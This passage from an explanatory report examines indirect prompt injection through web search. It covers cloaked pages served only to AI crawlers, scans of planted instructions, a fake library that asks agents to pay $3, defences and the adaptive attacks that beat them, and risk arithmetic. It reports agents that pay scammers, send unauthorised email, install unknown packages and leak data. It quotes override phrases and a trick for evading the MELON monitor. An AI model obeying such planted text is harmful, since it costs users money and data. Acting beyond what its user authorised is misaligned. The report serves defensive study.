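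Blocking eight user-content platforms would close this route on those sites. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, the agent used about two fewer pages per question and the average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. That loss is small, though they argue that the score misses much of what forum users contribute, and they may be right. The programmer could lose more, because the only person to have solved an obscure error may have posted the fix on a forum.

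Filtering out oddly worded text worked badly. One common filter rejects passages with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns their wording a low probability. The added recommendations had lower perplexity than ordinary forum posts, so the filter would have discarded the ordinary posts first. Chang's strings of optimised tokens did look odd, but repeating the hostile text lowered its perplexity below that of ordinary documents.

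WARP delivered recommendations, so its success rates apply only to false answers. A comment telling an agent to open a password file could reach it through the same thread at a similar rate, but those rates don't measure whether the agent would obey. Tenable tested a version of this by leaving an instruction in the comments on blogs it had set up and asking ChatGPT to summarise the post. The component that read the page followed the instruction. The user had named the page, so ChatGPT did not have to find it through search.

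### A bought or inserted result

Not knowing the query matters much less if the attacker can put an entry directly into the results. An advertiser can pay to appear beside chosen search terms, although the advertisement reaches the model only if the search tool passes it on. Someone who controls a proxy between the assistant and the search provider sees each query after the model has rewritten it and can write a matching result.

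Research on this route starts with the hostile page already in the results. Dong and colleagues inserted a single website and tested several designs of search agent, using 300 cases that covered five kinds of risk. In the most vulnerable configuration the attack succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, and misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage. The agent always received the page, so this figure is the success rate once a hostile page is in the results. The experiment was not designed to measure how often an attacker could get one there.

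Li and colleagues found that an attacker does better with an entry in the results of every query. A single advertisement may appear for one query and be missing from the next five, but a compromised proxy can supply a source that supports the attacker's claim every time the agent looks for confirmation.

### One page for people, another for AI crawlers

Even if an attacker promotes a page full of instructions, the search provider may decline to index it. Tenable's researchers expected Bing to do this, so their site checked the technical details sent with each page request and served the planted instruction only to visitors that looked like OpenAI's crawler. Bing and human visitors received a harmless page.

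Cloaking means serving different pages to different visitors. Website owners have long used it to show search engines a more attractive page than the one people see. A site can target AI systems with a single rule, because many crawlers identify themselves in a field called the user agent. The Hacker News (2025) describes this check as trivial. SPLX, an AI security company, tested the technique with a website for an invented designer named Zerphina Quortane. CyberScoop reported that the site sent AI crawlers a hidden version full of negative comments about her. Even with no instructions in it, such a page could cause an AI system to give false answers.

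An attacker can also use cloaking to get private data. For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built an internal site that showed people documentation for programmers but showed AI agents a demand to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's machine. Zychlinski tried it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so it shows that the attack can work on these three models but not how often it does. The programmer's assistant would be an easy target for such a page because it looks up documentation and can read private files.

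Cloaking also defeats the check a careful user is most likely to make, because someone who doubts an answer and opens the cited page will see the harmless version. Luo and colleagues note that the reader of a report can't tell a cloaked source from one the model invented. They also note that none of the 34 studies they surveyed examined cloaking against research agents.

An attacker can show hostile text only to visitors that the site recognises as AI systems, but how well this works depends on who collects the page. If the model sees only snippets that a general search engine prepared for everyone, the attacker has to show the hostile text to that engine too, and the page may lose rank. The attack is easier when an AI company's own crawler or the assistant's page fetcher requests the page. Stored copies of pages don't protect against it if a recognisable crawler collected them.

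Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their browser details to blend in with human visitors, and that security companies send crawlers in several disguises to expose cloaked pages. Changing the user agent alone may not be enough. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a method for telling AI agents apart by the timing of their traffic, traces in their network protocols, and the way they interact with a page. According to the same study, websites already serve misleading content to bots they detect, as a defence against unauthorised copying. The programmer's assistant could therefore bring back a false answer from a site whose owner intended no attack but mistook it for a scraper.

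## How much hostile text is already on the web?

Researchers wrote most of the hostile pages described so far. Evidence about what other people have planted comes mainly from scans of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages every month.

### Counting planted instructions

Google published one such scan in April 2026, in *AI threats in the wild*, a post by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande. A program searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then checked whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the remaining matches. A phrase search alone would not have been enough, because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

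Google's malicious category, which covers instructions meant to steal data or destroy files, grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Growth at that pace would triple the number in a year, but two dates aren't enough to tell whether it will continue.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked the matches, handling near-identical ones as groups, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000.

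This figure is a minimum, and it doesn't measure how often a search tool would encounter planted instructions, because search engines don't pick pages at random. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. About 45 percent of the instructions were in HTTP headers, which are fields a server sends before the page. A search tool that returns only snippets or page text would normally drop those fields.

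The threat to the programmer in the running example was a comment on a forum thread. Khodayari and colleagues found only 220 instructions in comments and other visitor posts, on 127 of the 1.2 billion pages. Website operators had planted 81 percent of all the instructions on their own sites. Most of the others were in material that outsiders supply and a platform hosts, such as job advertisements.

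### Pranks, defences, promotion and attacks

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more instructions from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers connected to the internet, and sorted the combined 15,387 by purpose. An instruction could have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
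| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do some other task |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Obtain private data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because nearly all of those instructions ask for some kind of garbage output, and a website owner who asks for random numbers may just want scrapers to go away. Only 157 contain destructive commands, such as deleting a database or every file on a machine. The host counts can also mislead. Half of the 2,042 hosts in the combined collection carry the same instruction, to return a fixed string indefinitely, and one person or piece of software may be responsible for all those copies.

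Attempts to leak data were therefore very rare, and attempts to hijack an action were uncommon. Google also found few attempts at data theft, and no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Many of its other examples were harmless, such as instructions for assistants to change their tone or add helpful context to their summaries. A more harmful one sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

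About 87 percent of the instructions in the combined collection were invisible to a human visitor. Most of these were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments in the page's code. Others were in tiny type or matched the background. The figure may be slightly high, because Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast fell below an accessibility standard, and many people can read such text. Site owners may also hide instructions without malice, since a message meant only for bots would clutter the page for everyone else.

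It takes a person to tell a prank from an attack, and people disagree. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026), describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but they differ a great deal:

- Three have an obvious victim. One gives steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, one directs payments to a donation link, and one contains a command to delete files, possibly backups.
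- Two promote their owners. One sends users to the site's own address, and the other asks assistants to credit a named consultant and also to keep inserting the word "cows".
- Two try to make an assistant refuse to discuss the page. One suggests a poem about corn instead, and the other carries the label "AI funnies".
- One asks for a secret API key (a credential for using an online service) but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so the author may have wanted to stop contestants from using AI.
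- One sends agents to an administration page, which could be an attack or a trap for bots.
- One uses wording that also appears on other sites, and Sewani thinks it may be a test of which systems obey.

Sewani takes shared wording as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates making up 95 percent of their collection, but they say their data does not show coordination. People who copy a joke or a protective notice from one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

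Other cases are more purposeful. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a page written to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements, and said it was the first such case it had seen. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, a summary of Unit 42's March 2026 report, adds that one page contained 24 separate injection attempts, presumably so that at least one would work.

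### Do these instructions work?

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs, and a person checked each output.

The models followed instructions in the page in 3.9 percent of runs when they received it as plain text, 1.1 percent when they received either its HTML code or a snapshot of its structure, and 0.2 percent when they received the server's raw response. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Small models followed the instructions most often, in 8 percent of plain-text runs. The closed-source models followed them in 5 of their 800 runs across all four formats.

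The figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because many of those inputs were too long for the models. The models failed in 20 percent of the HTML runs and 26 percent of the raw ones, so they couldn't follow the planted instruction in those runs. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.

These rates apply to crude text and a task with no tools. They don't show whether an agent would go on to send an email or delete a file, or how well models resist systematic attacks.

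### A fake library with a three-dollar licence

In mid-2026 the security company Zscaler found a website that closely fits the programmer's situation. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a page that looked like documentation for a fake Python library called requests-secure-v2. The page's author had filled its code with keywords so that it would rank well in searches for help with installing packages or fixing dependencies.

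The page claimed that a "MissingLicenseKeyException" would go away once the developer bought a licence key for $3.00. This claim and a Stripe payment link were in the page's JSON-LD, structured data that helps search engines interpret a page. Similar instructions were in a block of text placed thousands of pixels to the left of the screen, where no visitor would see it. The page also included instructions and code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed address. After a payment, the code displayed a made-up key.

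The scam also targeted people, since anyone who opened the page saw the same ways to pay. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media, other sites also asked for small sums, under pretexts such as settling copyright disputes and downloading market analyses.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of them paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so four in 26 is the share of models that could be fooled, not an attack success rate. A model that refused once might pay on another attempt. The test also doesn't show how often a search would have led an agent to the page.

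A small payment framed as a routine step arouses less suspicion than a demand for $5,000. A developer might well approve a $3 payment to get rid of an error, since many programming tools require a paid key. The programmer's assistant has no payment tool, but it could have told the programmer to pay.

Zscaler also found a second campaign, which was meant to make models give a false answer. A site at debank.auction imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the authoritative DeBank address and not to mention the word "auction". Zscaler asked the same number of models which addresses they trusted. None accepted the fake when the pages they received included the real site, but an assistant's search results may not include it. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web pages but not the official site, and Claude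 Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was all it had.

### How often search providers return malicious pages

Counting only planted instructions misses most of the danger in a programmer's search results, because a page can link to malware without giving the model any instructions. The WebSec Benchmark, which AIR Research Lab published on 23 November 2026, measures this wider range of malicious content. Faisal (2026) reports in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* that the lab sent 4,719 coding queries to eight search APIs: Brave, Exa, Firecrawl, Nimble, Parallel, Perplexity, Tavily and You.com.

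The lab started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents had fixed real problems on GitHub. It selected the 850 sessions with the most searching and wrote 50 plausible searches for each, modelled on the agents' work rather than copied from it. Because of this selection, the searches lean towards problems that need a lot of searching. They cover ordinary tasks such as debugging an error or choosing a library.

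Known-malicious content appeared in 534 searches, and every API returned some. The rate ranged from 0.8 percent of searches for the best API to 2.2 percent for the worst. If every query went to every API, there were 37,752 searches and the overall rate was 1.4 percent. At that rate, a programmer's assistant that runs ten searches a day would get a known-malicious result in its context about once a week.

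AIR includes prompt injection among six attack patterns, but Faisal does not report how many of the 534 searches returned an injected instruction. Other patterns include pages that imitate a package's name or documentation, and abandoned domains that an attacker has re-registered because they still rank in search results. A hostile result may do nothing. For example, one page ranked first for queries about cryptocurrency projects and linked to malware, but the download link no longer worked, so the lab had to recover the file from a web archive.

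An attacker may need to do very little, according to Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Criminals put fake copies of OpenClaw, an AI agent program, on GitHub, and Bing's AI-generated search results recommended them without the criminals having to buy an advertisement. An assistant that reads such results could give a false answer by repeating the recommendation, or take a hijacked action by installing the program.

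At least 534 of the benchmark's 282,000 results were malicious, or about one in 530, compared with one page in 124,000 for planted instructions in Common Crawl. Most of this gap probably comes from the benchmark's wider definition and its choice of topic, since attackers have good reasons to target people who install software. Search ranking may widen the gap, because criminals who pay for search engine optimisation want visitors, unlike bloggers who hide instructions as a joke.

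The number itself also warrants caution. AIR Research Lab belongs to AIR Security, which sells a firewall for AI agents and announced $50 million in funding in September 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The company benefits if search looks dangerous. The lab has not released its queries or its scanner, so outsiders can't check which pages it classed as malicious. Independent researchers have begun a similar test with a public method.

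### The missing victims

None of these scans or reports documents a person or company that lost money or data because a model obeyed an instruction on a web page. In the closest case, Zscaler's, the cryptocurrency address on the fake library page had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier fraud.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns. Zscaler's post reports no losses, and the only payments it shows an agent making were in Zscaler's own sandbox.

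However, real agents have run strangers' code inside real companies. The evidence comes from an experiment with llms.txt, a file in which a website describes its contents for AI tools. Researchers collected 8,265 of these files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. They found that 120 of the files, each on a different site, named a software package or domain that nobody had registered, so anyone could have claimed it.

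The researchers registered a handful and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The signals recorded which programs had started each installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. A criminal could have used the same method to run malware on those machines. The scans of Common Crawl would not have counted the files, because they contained a mistake in the website's own directions rather than a planted command.

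Attackers could also plant commands for AI agents on expired domains. In October, Antipov (2026) reported on 36 lapsed addresses where this was possible, in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"), but added that nobody has proved any mass compromise.

The lack of documented victims is only weak evidence that there are none. Someone who loses three dollars may never notice, and a programmer whose assistant leaks a password while fixing an error has no reason to investigate. To trace a discovered theft to a web page, an investigator would need a record of the pages the model had read.

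### Why crude payloads say little about targeted ones

All the scans search for well-known phrases, which models have also had the most opportunity to learn to resist. An attacker who avoids those phrases gets past the scans and may have a better chance of influencing the model. No phrase list would have caught the short product recommendations that Zhang and colleagues added to Reddit threads, because they contained no instructions.

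Common Crawl's coverage is also limited. It excludes email, pages behind a login, and most social media. It also misses hostile text on cloaked pages, which show its crawler a clean version. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and add that their method can miss instructions that are disguised, in languages other than English, or in images.

The larger problem is that a targeted attack barely changes the count. Someone who wants one company's credentials needs only one page aimed at its programmers' searches, and can take it down the next day. That page would be more dangerous to the programmers than a thousand planted jokes. The scans mostly found text that stays online. Of the pages Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained a planted instruction.

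None of this shows that targeted attacks are common. Google attributes the low sophistication it found to economics, since injection was difficult and misled models often still failed to carry out the malicious action. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as models become more capable and attackers automate their work.

The possible reward for planting hostile text is also growing. A hidden request for three dollars earns nothing unless some of the agents that read it can pay. Cequence, another security vendor, tracked AI agents' visits to its customers' websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*, 1.4 percent of visits by established agents in May 2026 involved an action such as signing in, booking or paying. By November the share was 13 percent.

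## Can models be trained, or results filtered, so that planted instructions fail?

As more agents become able to sign in to accounts and make payments, following planted instructions can do more harm. Developers can train a model to ignore these instructions, and operators can label them as untrusted or filter them out before the model reads them. A method that worked perfectly would stop every hijacked action and every leak that starts with a command on a page, but it would do little against a page that contains a false claim and no command.

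### Marking, training and screening

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, changes only the prompt. The operator's program marks the external text, for instance by putting an unusual symbol between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Both methods counter a planted instruction with another instruction, and the model may still follow the planted one.

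Training can make a model more likely to ignore planted instructions. To teach a priority order like OpenAI's, which ranks tool output lowest, a developer creates conversations in which messages of different rank conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to write a poem. The developer then rewards the model for writing the summary. The training also has to include harmless instructions that the model should follow, or the model may learn to refuse useful work.

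StruQ, short for "structured queries", reserves special tokens to separate the user's instruction from the data. A program deletes those tokens from any external text, so a web page can't forge the boundary. Developers also train the model on examples that have a command planted in the data and a correct response that follows only the user's instruction.

SecAlign goes further by also showing the model the wrong response. For an input x that contains a planted command, let y₊ be a response to the user's request and y₋ a response to the planted command. Training then reduces the quantity

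−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is that probability before this training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The quantity falls when training makes y₊ more likely and y₋ less likely. The formula doesn't include the reason y₋ is wrong, so the model may learn a general rule about data, or it may only learn to recognise commands that resemble the training examples.

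A detector is a separate model that classifies the main model's input or output as safe or unsafe. The program blocks whatever the detector flags, and the main model stays unchanged. Three of the four detectors that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. A search tool can drop flagged pages, as SearchInject's quarantine does.

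Other detectors look for changes in a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a test model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the suspect text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it.

MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a request to summarise the tool outputs from the first run. If the user asked the agent to email a colleague, the call that sends the email should appear only in the first run. A tool call that appears in both runs was probably prompted by the tool outputs, so MELON flags it.

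### AgentDojo

Researchers commonly test these defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a total of over 900 combinations. The tasks cover banking, travel booking, Slack chat, and office work with email and calendars.

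Each AgentDojo test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might want the agent to send a team lead a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants it to send calendar events to an outside server. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where a stranger's text could appear, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks, for example, whether the agent sent an email or transferred money, so no language model has to judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can carry it out.

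Researchers measure the attack success rate and also usefulness, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. A defence needs good results on both measures, because an agent that ignored all its email would never follow malicious instructions in an email but would also fail any task that required reading one.

AgentDojo has no search engine deciding which pages appear, so it doesn't measure exposure to planted pages. It also tests mainly for hijacked actions and leaked data, because a false answer usually doesn't change the mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues described their own attacks as relatively simple, but the benchmark is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applied it to 13 models from six providers. A low success rate for AgentDojo's ready-made attacks shows that a system resists those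 attacks, all of which the defence's designers could have studied.

### When the attacker can study the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material from the model.

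In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes hostile texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the scores to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In the reinforcement learning version, training also updates the attacking model's weights to favour whatever worked. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

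| Defence against prompt injection | Type | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on planted commands | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
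| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1 percent against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2 percent against Meta SecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case.

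Many of the successful texts present the malicious step as part of the user's task. One claims that company policy requires the assistant to delete a tracking file whenever it moves a meeting. Repeating the user's request doesn't help if the model believes that deleting the file is part of moving the meeting. A detector strict enough to catch this claim would also flag many genuine office notes. The programmer's assistant would have the same trouble with a forum comment that tells readers to delete a file before reinstalling a package, since real fixes often include such a step.

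Attackers who knew how MELON worked defeated it by adding an instruction to disregard the command if the system was only summarising the text. The malicious tool call then appeared in the first run but not in the second.

These results show that a successful attack exists for almost every case tested, but they don't show that a typical hostile page would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, the confidence score after every attempt. Someone who posts a comment on a forum can't see how the programmer's assistant reacts to it. But if the assistant is a commercial product, they can buy a subscription, practise on their own account, and post only the text that works. An operator's private configuration makes this practice less reliable.

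Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the planted instructions that scans have found on the web are unsophisticated. They also point out that training has made image-recognition models meaningfully more robust when developers generate new attacks against the model throughout training instead of using a fixed collection.

### What the developers report

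OpenAI now trains its models in a similar way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company uses in training while preserving the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent. Because the test also comes from GPT-Red, Astra may do worse against an attacker that searches differently.

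An outside test from Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, used 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first months of 2026. Each attack used planted text meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. With Astra's safeguards on, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed averaged 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

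Anthropic reports lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the company's system card, which gives rates of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The corresponding rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, had a rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. The benchmark used for these tests contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

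GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0 percent in Anthropic's card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the two tests differ in difficulty or set-up. Their results therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Both tests also replay a fixed collection of attacks, and a person who works on one model for a week may find an attack that isn't in either collection.

Anthropic has also published tests with attackers that adapt or make many more attempts. The results depend heavily on the safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that scan untrusted text.

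| Model and setting | What the rate measures | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Share of all attacks that succeeded, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Success of a single attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's own account of its browser defences. An earlier set of safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only slightly, to 7.6 percent. The improved safeguards also lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, from 13.8 to 2.0 percent, so improving the safeguards made more difference than using the newer model.

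The rows for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from two VentureBeat articles, and both models' results depended heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Opus 4.8 also did much worse in a browser than in a coding environment. In the browser test, professional attackers tried it on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. An operator therefore can't use coding results to predict how a search assistant will behave.

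The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an agent will meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Real attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so this bound may not hold for their attacks.

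ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic saying that the success rate of planted instructions drops to about zero when the company layers its defences. The layers he lists are the model's own training, probes that look for injections, and Auto Mode in the programming tool Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates.

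Outside researchers have tested systems closer to the programmer's assistant. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could read a company's internal documents and fetch web pages. They sent it to a blog post containing instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up a secret and send it to the attacker inside a web address. They also reworded the instructions, translated them into Hindi, encoded them and inserted invisible characters. They tried each variant once on a range of models and found that well-known attack patterns still succeeded. The agent had no protection beyond the model's own training.

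A year later, Luo and colleagues found that ordinary prompt injection was nearly ineffective in 3,520 research runs, although their injection detector failed against an attack that contained no instructions. The two studies used different models and goals, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress. But together with the developers' figures, the comparison suggests that copying a known attack onto a web page works much less often than it used to.

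A product can leak data even if its model is resistant to planted instructions. SuperAlign describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which an instruction hidden in an ordinary-looking file caused Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, to send private data out through a connection that its sandbox allowed. The attack worked on several Claude models without the user's explicit approval.

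### Might agents always fall for injections?

Attack success rates may be falling only because models have learned to recognise old attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the usual goal, separating instructions from data, is the wrong one. For example, an email asking for a travel refund might say that the head of department has approved it. The assistant needs to establish whether that is true, which it can't do by classifying the sentence as an instruction or as data. If it ignores all such statements, it will also ignore real approvals.

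Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. They apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker can falsify any of them, for example by forging a message in which the user gives permission.

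One test of existing defences used 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply and in the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores don't measure how well the detectors catch the commands they were built to find, because the emails contained none. The detectors also received only the email, with no information about what the user had authorised.

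SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, did worse than the original model. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2 percent of the emails that claimed authority, against 54.0 percent for the original. It also replied to 85.1 percent of the neutral emails, against 49.8 percent for the original, so the training seems to have made the model more likely to send email in general. In a separate test on 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6 percent of the injections to the user, while the original reported 89.8 percent.

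Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had one model write emails to deceive another. The attacking model could read the target's system prompt and revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the quoted thread. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 percent of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6 percent.

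Their theoretical argument compares a situation in which the user really has approved an action with one in which an attacker has forged the approval. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so if it acts with probability p in the first, it must also act with probability p in the second. The attack then succeeds with probability p, and the agent blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, however well the developer trains the model.

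The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. A digital signature can prove who sent a message, and the agent can ask the user or consult a company's records. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but they don't conclude that defences are futile.

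Web search is easier to defend than email in one respect. A colleague's email may well contain a genuine approval from the user, but a stranger's forum comment has no legitimate reason to authorise reading a password file. An operator could forbid the assistant to read such files on a web page's instructions and lose almost nothing. Harmful advice is harder to block, because a comment that recommends installing a package can be worded identically whether its writer solved the problem or planted malware in the package. A model can't be trained to tell the two comments apart, but a check on the package might reveal the malware.

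Those who find current failure rates good enough can argue that safety doesn't require a model that never fails, just as people use spam filters that miss some spam. A failure rate that would be reckless for an assistant with access to email and private files might be acceptable for one that reads public pages and can only write summaries. This argument requires knowing the failure rate against the attackers the assistant will face, and the adaptive experiments show how far a fixed test can understate it.

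Developers make limited claims about their defences. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims only that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic, describing Opus 4.5's browser defences, considered it a "meaningful risk" for an adaptive attacker to succeed 1 percent of the time. Google DeepMind (2025) called protection against indirect injection an ongoing process. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks there may never be a complete cure.

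### A small risk, many searches

Even a low attack success rate can add up. With an exposure rate e and an attack success rate s, a single search passes without a successful attack with probability 1 − es. If searches are independent of one another, the chance of at least one successful attack in n searches is

1 − (1 − es)ⁿ

Suppose hostile instructions reach the model in 1 percent of searches. The table shows the chance that they succeed at least once, first over 1,000 searches and then over a year in which the programmer's assistant runs ten searches a day.

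| Attack success rate (s) | 1,000 searches | 3,650 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 63% | 97% |

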